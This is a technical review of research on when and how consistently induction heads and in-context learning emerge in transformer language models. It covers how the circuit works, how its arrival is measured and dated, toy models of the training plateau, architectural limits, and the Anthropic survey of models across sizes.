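# How consistently induction heads and in-context learning stages appear across random seeds and model sizes

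## Induction heads, in-context learning and how their arrival is timed

An induction head is a small part of a transformer language model that continues patterns from earlier in the text. If "Dursley" came after "Mrs" a paragraph ago, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley" when "Mrs" appears again. Transformers with two or more layers usually acquire these heads during a short period early in training. Their general ability to use earlier text, known as in-context learning, rises sharply at about the same time. Researchers call this period the phase change. It is among the best-understood examples of a sudden change inside a neural network, so it is a good case for studying whether such changes recur, and at the same point in training, when a model is trained with different random starting weights or many times as many parameters.

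A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it outputs a probability for each token that could come next. The loss at a position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. Loss is measured in nats, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. In each training update, the model processes a batch of sequences and an algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the loss. A random seed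 fixes the arbitrary choices in a run, usually the initial weights and often the order of the data.

### The two-head circuit

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study from Anthropic, describes how two heads in different layers predict that B will follow the sequence A B C A, where each letter stands for an arbitrary token.

The previous-token head sits in the earlier layer. At every position, it attends to the previous token and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. The second position then holds its own token, B, and a record that the token before it was A. The third position likewise holds C and a record of the B before it.

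The induction head sits in a later layer. At the fourth position, it forms a query from the current token, A, and compares it with a key from each earlier position. The keys come from the part of the residual stream that the previous-token head wrote to, so the best match is the second position, which has an A just before it. Most of the head's attention goes there. The head then reads the token B from that position and raises B's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Matching and copying use separate weights, so B does not affect where the head attends, even though it is all that the head copies.

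Without the previous-token head the match could not happen, since the second position would hold B and nothing about A. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested this account directly in two-layer attention-only models, in a comment published alongside the Anthropic study. Scherlis replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much this recovered of the difference in loss between the intact model and the model with that head deleted. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to exact A B … A matches, and otherwise to the first token) recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. The previous-token head therefore does almost exactly what the account requires, while the induction head also does something looser than exact matching.

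The induction rule relies on text repeating itself, so it can make predictions worse when the text doesn't. Olsson and colleagues compared predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* from before and after the phase change. The later model was much better at predicting the end of "Dursleys", a name that recurs throughout the passage. It was worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because both earlier cases of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley".

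### Measures of induction and of in-context learning

In a small attention-only model, a researcher can find this circuit by reading the weights. MLPs make this much harder, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Because the tokens are random, ordinary knowledge of which words go together can't explain that behavior. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one and its output raises that token's logit.

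The prefix-matching score measures the attention half of the definition. For a sequence of *n* random tokens followed by an exact copy, the score of head *h* is

$$\text{PS}(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n}\alpha^{h}(i,\;i-n+1)$$

where $\alpha^{h}(i,j)$ is the share of its attention that the head at position *i* gives to position *j*. The earlier occurrence of the current token is at position *i − n*, so position *i − n* + 1 holds the token that came after it. A score of 1 means that all the attention lands where induction requires.

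The test differs between papers. Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens in four copies. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) used 50 tokens in two copies, with shorter sequences for models that could not take that many. Scores from very short contexts need care, because a head with only four positions to choose from scores about 0.25 by spreading its attention evenly. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and concluded that a model with a context of four tokens would need a score of 0.72 to count as better than chance.

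A high prefix-matching score does not quite prove that a head is an induction head. In Anthropic's models above 16 layers, a few heads scored well on prefix matching but negatively on copying, so they fail the definition, which requires both. Logit attribution measures copying. It passes a head's output through the matrices that lead straight to the model's logits, then calculates the correct token's share of the positive contribution. It leaves out whatever later layers do with the head's output. In practice the two scores move closely together, and Aoyama and colleagues mostly report the prefix-matching score alone.

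Unlike those two measures, which describe single heads, associative-recall accuracy describes the whole model. It is the fraction of positions in the second copy of the same repeated sequence where the model's top prediction is the correct token. The same test can also give the correct token's average rank among the model's predictions.

None of these three measures says much about ordinary text. For that, Olsson and colleagues introduced the in-context learning score,

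$$\text{ICL score}=\mathbb{E}\,[L_{500}]-\mathbb{E}\,[L_{50}]$$

where $L_k$ is the loss at the *k*-th token of a text and the average runs over many texts. A model that gains from the extra 450 tokens of context has a lower loss at the later position, so a more negative score is better. (The same paper flips the sign in places.) The gap between the two positions was below 0.15 nats before the phase change and about 0.4 nats after it. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token roughly one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average.

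The choice of positions 500 and 50 was somewhat arbitrary, and other pairs gave similar results. A more serious problem is that the score is a difference between the two positions, so it can stay flat while the model improves at both, and it can improve because the model got worse at position 50. Something similar seems to have happened when Olsson and colleagues deleted heads that had nothing to do with induction. Measured in-context learning mostly went up, apparently because the model could now use context to predict tokens that it used to predict without it.

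"In-context learning" can also mean few-shot learning, which is probably the more familiar meaning. In few-shot learning, a prompt shows several worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and the model completes a new one. The in-context learning score averages over all kinds of text and doesn't test a particular task. The two abilities overlap, but a model could change in one and hardly at all in the other, and later work attributes few-shot learning largely to other heads, called function-vector heads. From here on, in-context learning means the decrease in loss from earlier to later tokens in a text, unless few-shot learning is named.

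### How much the heads contribute

Induction heads and in-context learning could arrive together without the heads producing the learning, so Olsson and colleagues tested the link in small models by ablation, which means deleting a head from a trained model and measuring how much worse the model does. They ran the model once and recorded all its attention patterns, then ran it again with those patterns fixed and one head's output set to zero. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from the induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Ablation results are easiest to interpret in these models, because the heads' contributions to the logits are very nearly additive and only attention heads can bring in information from earlier tokens. In small models with MLPs, the induction heads clearly contributed too, but a head can also matter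 there through its effect on an MLP. Olsson and colleagues therefore regard the evidence that induction heads account for most of the in-context learning in these models as only suggestive.

Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their large models. The compute required grows faster than model size, because a larger model has more heads to ablate and each ablation requires running a larger model. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, the 2022 evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning was therefore correlational, since head scores and the in-context learning score rose during the same period of training. Olsson and colleagues offer a plausible alternative explanation, which is that the model may be learning in that period how to combine heads across layers in general, and induction heads are just one result.

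In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the small-model result also has a limit. Deleting a head from a saved model shows that the model needs the head at that point in training, but it doesn't show whether the head's formation gave the model the ability. Finding that out takes an experiment on training itself.

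### Putting a date on the change

The phase change happens over a period of training, so researchers comparing its timing in two runs have to choose a point on a curve. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, use the first saved checkpoint at which a score exceeds a fixed threshold. They chose this rule because it is less sensitive to small fluctuations in the curve than a slope is.

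Other researchers do use slopes. Olsson and colleagues picked out their phase-change window from the derivative of the in-context learning score. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied attention heads that track grammar in BERT, a model that fills in hidden words, and dated the jump in a score *f* at the time *t* that maximises

$$[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]$$

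for some fixed interval Δ. Later papers describe this as the sharpest slope. Strictly, the formula finds the sharpest bend, where the curve accelerates most, and that comes earlier than the steepest point of the climb.

Aoyama and colleagues fit three straight segments to the prefix-matching curve, one each for the flat start, the climb and the plateau. They define the emergence point as the first knot, where the flat segment meets the climb. The slope of the middle segment separately measures how fast the heads strengthen once they have begun to form.

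An invented example shows why the choice matters. Suppose the best head's score in one run stays at zero until update 1,000, climbs steadily to 0.8 at update 2,000 and then levels off. The first knot is at 1,000, a threshold of 0.3 gives 1,375, and a real curve with rounded corners would be steepest around 1,500. A second run also starts to climb at update 1,000 but reaches only 0.4 by update 2,000. Its knot is the same and its steepest point is about the same, but the threshold date moves to 1,750, and with a threshold of 0.5 the run never has a phase change. Threshold dates therefore depend on how strong the heads become as well as when they form. The knot avoids this, but it assumes that three straight lines describe the curve, and Aoyama and colleagues concede that the fit to any single run can be noisy.

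The measured timing also depends on which score is used. In a 125-million-parameter model that Aoyama and colleagues use as an illustration, the prefix-matching score, logit attribution and the correct token's average rank all shift together, and associative-recall accuracy follows slightly later. This is partly because accuracy counts only the top-ranked token, so a model can raise the correct token from last place to second in a vocabulary of 50,257 without any change in accuracy.

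This is part of a wider dispute, which Barez and colleagues review, over whether sudden gains in ability are artefacts of all-or-nothing scoring. Some are, but others persist under continuous measures, and a lag between attention and accuracy can be real. In all three BERT runs that Chen and colleagues plot, heads began to track grammar before accuracy on a grammar test jumped, and the jumps remained under continuous measures. Dates for "induction" are therefore not comparable when one paper takes them from attention and another from accuracy.

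### Checkpoints, updates and tokens

No method for dating a change during training can recover what happened between two saved snapshots of a model. Anthropic's researchers trained their small models for 10,000 updates and saved a snapshot every 50 updates, or about every 50 million tokens, which is often enough to follow the phase change closely.

The snapshots of the full-scale models were taken at doubling intervals, 14 or 15 in all, so they can time a change only to within a factor of two. One comes at 2,048 updates, or 2.15 billion tokens, and the next at 4,096 updates, which is about 4.3 billion tokens for the four smaller of the six models. Olsson and colleagues place the phase change at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, a window that contains exactly one snapshot from each of those four models. A model that changed at 2.2 billion tokens and one that changed at 4.2 billion would therefore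 appear to change at the same time. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their caveats, where they call co-occurrence across only 15 points in time weaker evidence.

Public models often lack checkpoints early enough to study how induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues found only one family, Pythia, that has them. The first checkpoint of OLMo, another open family, comes after about 4 billion training tokens, when induction heads have probably already formed.

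Researchers report timing in either updates or tokens. Multiplying the number of updates by the batch size (sequences per update) and the context size (tokens per sequence) gives the number of tokens. If two runs differ in batch or context size, which one forms induction heads first can depend on the unit used. Aoyama and colleagues trained a two-layer model with a context of 1,024 tokens at several batch sizes, with three seeds for some of them. Converting their averages for batch sizes of 16 and 512 gives the following.

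| Batch size | Tokens per update | Emergence in updates | Emergence in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16,384 | about 3,200 | about 53 million |
| 512 | 524,288 | about 810 | about 430 million |

With the larger batch, induction heads emerge four times earlier when measured in updates but eight times later when measured in tokens. A claim that "larger batches speed up induction heads" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the measure. The two measures always agree when batch size and context size stay the same, as they normally do in a comparison of seeds. Checkpoint spacing also limits how precisely the timing can be known. The figure of 430 million lies between checkpoints at 400 and 500 million tokens, and its apparent precision comes from the fitted line.

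### Four senses of consistency

The claim that induction heads form consistently can mean that the events happen in the same order, that they happen at the same time in training, that the same heads are involved, or that the heads end up equally strong. Evidence for one may be very weak evidence for the others.

Agreement in order is the least demanding kind. Two runs agree in order if the same changes happen in the same sequence, for instance attention changing before accuracy, even if the changes happen at very different times. The runs in the table could share an order while differing eightfold in tokens. Some researchers also compare the order of whole stages of training, which they mark off with the local learning coefficient, a measure of how degenerate the loss landscape is near the current weights. Agreement in time is more demanding, and it is defined only relative to a score, a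 dating method, a clock and the spacing of the checkpoints.

Heads within a layer are interchangeable before training, so it means nothing if the third head becomes an induction head in one run and the seventh does in another. Useful comparisons between seeds are the layer in which induction heads appear, how many there are and what they do. Between model sizes, even the layer number is not comparable. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in the last layer of their small attention-only models, but mostly in the first half of their 24-layer and 40-layer models.

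Runs that agree in everything else can still differ in final strength. In the BERT runs of Chen and colleagues, the grammar-tracking heads appeared in the same brief window under every seed, but the seeds then differed in how stable the structure remained. Strength also depends on the measure. The in-context learning score levelled off near 0.4 nats in Anthropic's models, whether they had two layers or 13 billion parameters. That score describes whole models, so the individual heads may not have been equally strong. It also can't show variation across seeds, because Olsson and colleagues trained each of their 34 models once, and all the models that shared a dataset saw the same examples in the same order.

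## How the circuit assembles and which architectures can form it

A previous-token head barely lowers the loss until a later head uses the information it writes, and without that information an induction head has nothing to match against. Even a head that attends to the right token helps only if its output raises that token's logit. Training adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would lower the loss with all other weights held fixed. Each part therefore gets almost no training signal until the others work at least a little, and then all of them improve quickly.

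### Why joint dependence produces a jump

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, make this argument exact with a toy problem that has no attention in it. Three vectors **a**, **b** and **c** must together reproduce a target product (marked with stars):

$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a_i^{*}b_j^{*}c_k^{*}-a_ib_jc_k\right)^2$$

The gradient for each vector contains the product of the other two, so when all three are zero every gradient is zero. That point is a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. A small step of size ε in a direction where the loss falls lowers it only in proportion to ε³. With two vectors the decrease would be proportional to ε², so each extra vector makes the starting region flatter. When Singh and colleagues fixed **b** and **c** at their final values, **a** converged exponentially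 with no plateau.

A version with single numbers shows why the timing could be sensitive to the starting weights. Suppose three numbers all start at a small value *s* and are trained so that their product reaches 1. Under continuous gradient descent, each number *x* grows at the rate *x*²(1 − *x*³), and the plateau lasts for a time of about 1/*s*. Starting at 0.05 instead of 0.1 therefore doubles the plateau's length. With two numbers instead of three, halving the starting value would only add a fixed delay. An arbitrary difference in starting weights could greatly change when the phase change happens without altering what happens in it. The doubling won't carry over directly to real networks, because they usually train with optimisers such as Adam that enlarge the steps taken on small gradients.

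### Supplying the parts in advance

To test whether an attention network behaves like the toy problem, Singh and colleagues trained a two-layer network with eight heads per layer and no MLPs on a few-shot task. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again, as in A 0 B 1 A, where the right answer is 0. The pairing of characters with labels changed at random between sequences, so the network could not memorise it. Accuracy first stuck at about 50%, when the network split its probability between only the two labels in the context, out of five possible labels. It then rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

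Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping, which overwrites chosen activations with ideal values throughout training while the rest of the network learns as usual. They clamped activations rather than weights because networks with different initial weights store the same information in different directions of the residual stream, so one network's first layer works poorly with another's second layer. They left only one second-layer head active in these runs to study one circuit at a time.

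| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a phase change |
| Attention to the previous token | Passing that token on, matching, copying to the output | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token head | Matching, copying to the output | A phase change that took a little over a third as long |
| Copying to the output | The previous-token head, matching | Short plateau, then a quick phase change |
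| The previous-token head and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| The previous-token head and matching | Copying to the output | A smooth exponential, with no phase change |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three sub-circuits interact: the previous-token head, the match between query and key, and the copying of the label to the output. Each forms more or less smoothly once the other two are in place. This pattern held across the five initialisations the researchers tried. Earlier accounts focused on the first two sub-circuits and tended to assume that copying was easy.

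In the second row, a perfect previous-token pattern in one head made the phase change happen only slightly earlier in this task, even though many researchers track attention to the previous token as a sign that induction is on its way. When Singh and colleagues forced the pattern on all eight first-layer heads, the model learned much more slowly, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying.

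Testing the same parts in saved checkpoints can be misleading. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from an ordinary run, gave each one a perfect matching pattern and measured the loss. Copying still seemed to arrive in a jump, although it improves smoothly when the network trains with perfect matching from the start. In the ordinary run, copying had been held back until matching developed. So a sudden rise in one component's score doesn't show that the component is hard to learn, or that it caused the jump.

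Clamping can also show which part of the circuit a change in the data slows. Adding more kinds of character slowed matching but not copying, while adding more labels slowed copying and had little effect on how long matching took. Both changes delayed the phase change in the full network. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but they did not test this.

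### How several heads share the work

All eight second-layer heads in the full network came to behave to some degree like induction heads. Head 3 formed first and became the strongest. It reached 98% accuracy with the other seven switched off, and those seven together did about as well without it. The heads' contributions add up and overlap, so deleting any single head except Head 3 made almost no difference. Testing the heads only by deleting them one at a time would therefore have made most of them appear to do nothing.

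The surplus heads make training faster. Singh and colleagues retrained the network from the same initial weights with only one second-layer head active at a time. Every head learned the task, but later than the full network did. Head 3 was also the quickest alone, which fits the idea that the head that reduces the loss fastest becomes the strongest. The other heads did not keep the same order. Head 1 was the second to form in the full network but the third slowest alone.

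The connections between layers are just as mixed. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token. One of them fed three different induction heads, and the strongest induction head could work with any of the three. When Singh and colleagues deleted the other five first-layer heads but preserved the second layer's attention patterns, accuracy fell to 34%. Deleting the three previous-token heads in the same way left accuracy at 99.85%. The five heads were evidently helping to prepare what the induction heads copied, a role that the simple two-head account omits.

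Because of this redundancy, whether two runs form the same heads is a doubtful basis for comparing them. One network might rely on a single strong head and another on several weaker ones, and the two could be equally accurate while their highest prefix-matching scores differ. Redundancy may also make the timing of the circuit's formation more consistent across seeds, since a network with many candidate heads depends less on the starting weights of any one of them. This claim about timing is an inference from the single-head runs, and a proper test would vary the number of heads over many seeds.

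### A model of the cliff

If no part can be learned before the others, something must get training started. In *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, Reddy (2024) finds that a crude strategy, which the network learns first, does this. The task resembles the one above, but each context has eight labeled items and there are 32 possible labels. The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by an MLP that chooses the label.

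Accuracy rose slowly before it jumped. During the slow phase, the network learned to answer with one of the labels in the context, which raises accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Previous-token attention in the first layer and attention to the correct label in the second appeared only at the jump. Reddy calls the curves remarkably reproducible across six seeds, but aligned them at the point where accuracy passed 50%. This alignment removes any differences in timing, so the curves show agreement only in the order and shape of the changes.

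Reddy then reduces the network to three numbers. The strength of previous-token attention is β, the strength of matching is α, and ξ measures how well the final classifier turns a label it receives into the right output. For *N* labels in the context and *M* possible labels, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\log\left(1+(N-1)e^{-z}+(M-N)e^{-z'}\right)$$

with

$$z=\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}\,\xi,\qquad z'=\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}\,\xi,\qquad y=\alpha\,\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+N}$$

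The fraction in *y* is the share of attention that a label gives to the item just before it. This share times α sets how much more strongly the target attends to the correct label than to everything else in the context. The correct label's logit exceeds those of the other labels in the context by *z*, and those of labels absent from the context by *z′*.

With *M* = 32 and *N* = 8, training proceeds as follows.

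1. All three numbers start at zero, and the loss is log 32, or 3.47 nats. Changing β has no effect because α multiplies it, and changing α has no effect because ξ multiplies it. Only ξ has a slope to follow, of size (*M* − *N*)/(*M*(2*N* + 1)), which is about 0.044.
2. As ξ grows, *z′* grows with it, while *z* stays at zero. The model rules out the 24 absent labels and can't yet choose among the eight present. If nothing else changed, the loss would level off at log 8, or 2.08 nats.
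3. A larger ξ gives α a slope, and a larger α gives β one. Both raise *y*, which enters through an exponential, so each improvement increases the value of the next. The loss falls off what Reddy calls a cliff.

The plateau in Singh and colleagues' experiments looks like the second step with two labels in the context, since 50% accuracy corresponds to a loss of log 2.

Reddy's account predicts that the starting point becomes a saddle when every possible label appears in every context. Picking a label from the context at random is then no better than chance, so the term with *M* − *N* disappears and ξ loses its initial slope. Reddy tested this by setting *M* and *N* to eight and running six seeds. Two reached the in-context solution, and four drifted slowly to a worse one. The full network was unreliable in the same way. In that setting, whether an induction head formed depended on the seed,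 because the data had removed the easy first step of picking labels from the context at random.

The three-number model may not apply directly to language models because it leaves out the noise from random batches and treats token vectors as having unlimited dimensions. Many language models also use the same matrix to convert tokens to vectors and to produce logits, a practice called weight tying. Reddy points out that this could align the output stage from the start and make the slow phase unnecessary.

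### Later accounts of the plateau

Work from 2025 mostly supports the idea of a few dependent parts. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a model whose training reduces to 19 numbers, only three of which become large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the query attend to the correct label, and the last outputs that label. Without the other sixteen, the induction head emerged just as well and slightly sooner. A helpful first step of the kind Reddy describes can therefore be part of the circuit's output stage rather than a separate skill that the network later abandons.

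*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) is more specific about how long the wait should be. In its simplified theory, feedforward weights have to align with the task before attention can learn where to look, and longer sequences prolong the plateau. On an associative-recall task, where a model sees pairs of tokens and must return the partner of one of them, the measured plateau closely followed

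$$T_{\text{plateau}}=0.55\,V^{0.79}P^{2.25}$$

where *V* is the vocabulary size and *P* the number of pairs in the context. Doubling the vocabulary lengthens the plateau by about 70%, and doubling the number of pairs makes it nearly five times as long. (Repetition in the data shortens it.) The direction of the vocabulary effect matches the slower copying that Singh and colleagues saw with more labels. The exponents belong to this task and are no guide to the date of a phase change in ordinary text.

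A flat loss can also hide steady improvement. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports that in small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks, such as summing the numbers in a moving window, attention improved gradually before the loss suddenly dropped. Meanwhile, the models repeated their outputs and their internal vectors became nearly alike. This doesn't quite match Reddy's result, where structured attention appeared only at the jump, though the tasks and measures differ. Still, it is another reason to expect dates based on attention to come earlier than dates based on the loss.

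Before the phase change, a language model's loss keeps falling rather than sitting on a plateau, because the model is still learning word frequencies and common phrases. Olsson and colleagues saw a small bump in the loss curve, the only stretch of training where the curve was not convex. A plateau and drop in one component, added to smooth improvement everywhere else, would look much like this bump. But mathematicians best understand how training moves from one saddle to the next in deep linear networks, and Barez and colleagues judge that the theory's connection to specialised attention heads in realistic transformers is not yet fully established.

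### What one layer lacks

If the phase change depends on assembling several parts, changing the architecture can remove one of them or build it in. A standard one-layer transformer has no earlier layer to hold the previous-token head. An attention head in its only layer computes each score from the attending token and the attended token, so in the sequence A B C A, nothing marks B as the token that followed A. The head could recognise and attend to the first A, but that position holds no information about B. Consistent with this, Olsson and colleagues saw no induction heads and little in-context learning in their ordinary one-layer model.

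There is also a formal limit. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, consider a one-layer model that must always return the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current one. With *h* heads, embedding dimension *m* and *p* bits of precision, a model that does this on every input of length *n* must satisfy

$$h\,m\,p=\Omega(n)$$

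which means that the product has to grow at least in proportion to the input length. Two layers can manage with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of *n*, provided the vocabulary is no larger than the input is long.

The proof relates the model to a communication problem between two people. Alice has a list of *k* bits, and Bob has an index and wants the bit at that position in her list. If only Alice can send a message, she must send at least *k* bits, because she doesn't know which one Bob wants. To pose this as an induction task, Alice's bits go at the even positions of a sequence. Bob fills the odd positions, with a question mark just before the bit he wants and zeros elsewhere, and adds a final question mark at the end. A model that performs induction must output the bit Bob wants at the final question mark.

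In a single layer, each head's output is a weighted average over all positions, and the weights on Alice's tokens do not depend on what Bob wrote. Alice can therefore compute her share alone and send Bob one average vector and one total weight per head, which takes about *h* × *m* × *p* bits. Bob adds his share and computes the answer. Since no message shorter than *k* bits can work, *h* × *m* × *p* must be at least *k*, up to a constant factor. The argument fails for two layers because the first layer can mark each of Alice's bits with the token before it, which Bob chose, so Alice can no longer compute her share alone.

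This theorem explains less about real one-layer models than its title suggests. A layer with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has a product of about 147,000, far above a context of 1,024 tokens, so the bound hardly constrains a model of that size. To solve an induction task with one layer, such a model would presumably have to squeeze the whole context into a few weighted sums and unpack it afterwards, and training does not seem to find such solutions. Sanford and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which Bietti and colleagues had difficulty training one-layer transformers on an induction task but succeeded with two layers. The restriction also assumes that A and B are separate tokens. If the input packs an item and its label into one vector, a single head can match on one half and copy the other.

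### What two layers can represent

*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each are enough for basic induction, even without an MLP. The first layer needs only relative position to find the previous token, and the second needs only similarity of content to find the match.

Predicting real text often requires matching more than one token. In "the United States of", for example, "of" alone is little help in predicting the next word. An induction head of order *k* finds earlier occurrences of the last *k* tokens, and the ideal version predicts each next token in proportion to how often it followed them. Earlier constructions needed either *k* heads in the first layer or a third layer. In *What One Cannot, Two Can*, Ekbote and colleagues (2025) prove that two layers with one head each are enough for any *k*.

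In this construction, the first head takes a weighted sum of the *k* tokens before each position, with weights in powers of three so that the order of the tokens matters. The second layer has to compare this with a similar sum at the end of the text that includes the current token. The MLP between the layers computes that second sum by removing the oldest token from the first head's output and adding the current one. Other constructions used an extra head or layer for this step. The second-layer head then scores each earlier position by the cosine similarity of the two sums, which reaches 1 only when all *k* tokens match.

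Showing that a model can represent a circuit doesn't show that training will find it, or when. Ekbote and colleagues prove that gradient descent learns the circuit, but their proof covers only *k* = 1 and a reduced model. They assume that the MLP already works, train the positional weights, then freeze those and train the strength of matching. Because they fixed the order of learning in advance, the proof can't explain why the parts form in a particular order or why they form so abruptly. They also trained a complete two-layer model on sequences with *k* = 3, and its attention patterns resembled the construction.

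### Giving every head the previous token

Olsson and colleagues turned the depth requirement into an experiment. They changed the key at each position *j* to a mixture of its own key and the one before it, which they call a smeared key:

$$k_j\;\leftarrow\;s\,k_j+(1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here *s* lies between 0 and 1, and training sets it separately for each head. The first token keeps its original key. If *s* is close to 0, then in the sequence A B C A the key at B's position is nearly A's key, so the query from the second A matches it. The value at that position still comes from B, so the head copies B, and induction needs only one head in one layer.

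With this change, one-layer models acquired the in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and models with two or more layers acquired it earlier than their ordinary versions. The clamping results suggest that this happens because smeared keys do roughly the job of a previous-token head, leaving the model to learn matching and copying. In the network of Singh and colleagues, providing the previous-token part made the phase change much quicker.

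This is clearly stronger causal evidence than seeing two curves rise together. It also counts against the alternative explanation that models are learning to combine heads across layers in general, because a one-layer model has no second layer and still improved. But the change lets every head attend based on two neighboring tokens, which may help prediction in ways other than induction.

Olsson and colleagues rate the experiment as weak evidence for large models. Smeared keys make a smaller difference to models that can already build the circuit. The result identifies a minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, but a model with dozens of layers may have others that contribute as much. The mechanism could also change later in training while the in-context learning score stays flat.

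Other modifications can also lift the one-layer restriction. *Phase Space Attention* (2026) proposes a different attention operation for this purpose and shows mathematically that attention to the correct token rises sharply as one of the operation's settings increases. That setting is not training time, and the paper explicitly makes no claim about how or when a model would learn to use the operation.

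### Other circuits with the same behavior

GPT-2 has an alternative induction circuit that relies on position. The model adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream at the start, so heads can copy positions as they copy tokens. In the sequence A B C A, an earlier head at the second A attends to the first A and copies its position, 1. A later head uses this to form a query for the next position, 2, and so attends to B. Researchers sometimes call this pointer arithmetic. Like the standard circuit, it needs two layers, but the earlier head's output feeds into the later head's query instead of its key, and it uses no previous-token head.

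This route suits GPT-2, which writes position into the residual stream. Many later models, including the Pythia family, use rotary encodings, which apply position only inside the attention calculation, so there is no ready-made position to copy. The prefix-matching score can't distinguish the two circuits because the final head attends to the same token in both. Two runs could get the same score using different mechanisms, and a study that dated induction by when previous-token heads appear would miss the positional version.

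When Singh and colleagues forced one head to attend only to the wrong label, the network still learned the task by copying both labels from the context and subtracting the wrong one. This alternative solution sometimes formed without forcing when there were only two possible labels, but not when there were more, perhaps because imperfect versions of it work badly. Ordinary training therefore won't necessarily produce a circuit, even if a constrained network can learn it.

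### Beyond the standard transformer

Changing the MLPs seems to matter less than changing attention. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares three models with about a billion active parameters. OLMo and OLMoE were both trained on DCLM data, but OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many MLPs. The induction circuit reached its final size at 20 to 23 billion tokens in both models. In the third model, trained on a different text dataset called the Pile, the circuit reached its final size at about 6 billion tokens. The dataset is an obvious possible explanation for the difference, though models from different families also differ in their training settings.

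Recurrent and state-space models, such as Mamba, read text in order and carry forward a state of fixed size, whereas a transformer keeps a key and a value for every earlier token. A simpler form of the message argument applies to them. If a model reads *k* different tokens, each followed by a random bit, and must then recall the bit for whichever token is repeated, its state must hold all *k* bits before the repeat arrives, however many layers it has. A model with a fixed-size state therefore cannot copy perfectly from arbitrarily long contexts, though it can still copy from short ones or keep selected details from long ones.

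Hybrid models, which combine recurrent and attention layers, escape this limit because their attention layers keep the earlier tokens. Induction might even be easier for them to learn. A recurrent layer can easily carry the previous token forward one position, and an attention layer above it could do the matching and copying, much as a single layer with smeared keys does. By analogy with the smeared-key result, such a model should form the circuit early, but this is only a prediction.

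The experiments of Olsson, Singh, Reddy and their colleagues all used attention-based models, so they don't show when a recurrent or hybrid model acquires an equivalent ability, or whether the timing varies with the seed. A fair comparison would have to use associative-recall accuracy on repeated random tokens, which requires only a model's predictions, because a purely recurrent model has no attention weights from which to compute a prefix-matching score.

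## Timing across model sizes

Once a transformer has the two layers that induction requires, making it larger seems to have little effect on when the phase change happens, even though larger models usually need fewer tokens to reach a given loss and have more heads that could become induction heads. The evidence that larger models don't change much sooner comes from models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, but most of it can date the change only to within a factor of two.

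### The 34-model survey

The 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues still covers the widest range of model sizes. Its 34 models are as follows, with parameter counts excluding embeddings.

| Series | Models | Sizes | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | 6 | 1 to 6 layers | Mostly web text and books, about 10% Python code |
| Small, with MLPs | 6 | 1 to 6 layers | The same |
| Both small series again | 12 | 1 to 6 layers | Internet books only |
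| Full-scale, with MLPs | 6 | 4 to 40 layers, 13 million to 13 billion parameters | An improved version of the first mixture |
| Smeared keys, with ordinary controls | 4 | 1 and 2 layers | The same as the first two series |

Every small model has a 768-dimensional residual stream and 12 heads per layer, so within a series only the depth varies. The full-scale models also grow in width, from 512 dimensions to 5,120. All of them have a context of 8,192 tokens. For the first 2,048 updates, they all process about a million tokens per update, so comparing them by tokens is equivalent to comparing them by updates. The 24-layer and 40-layer models then switch to larger updates.

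Every model with at least two layers went through a phase change, and over three quarters of the final in-context learning formed during it. Predictions had largely stopped improving around the 50th token before the change, but afterwards they kept improving well beyond it. A bump in the loss curve appeared at the same time, and in the small models this was the first point where the curve separated from that of a one-layer model. The only models in the survey without a phase change were the ordinary one-layer models, whose loss curves had no bump.

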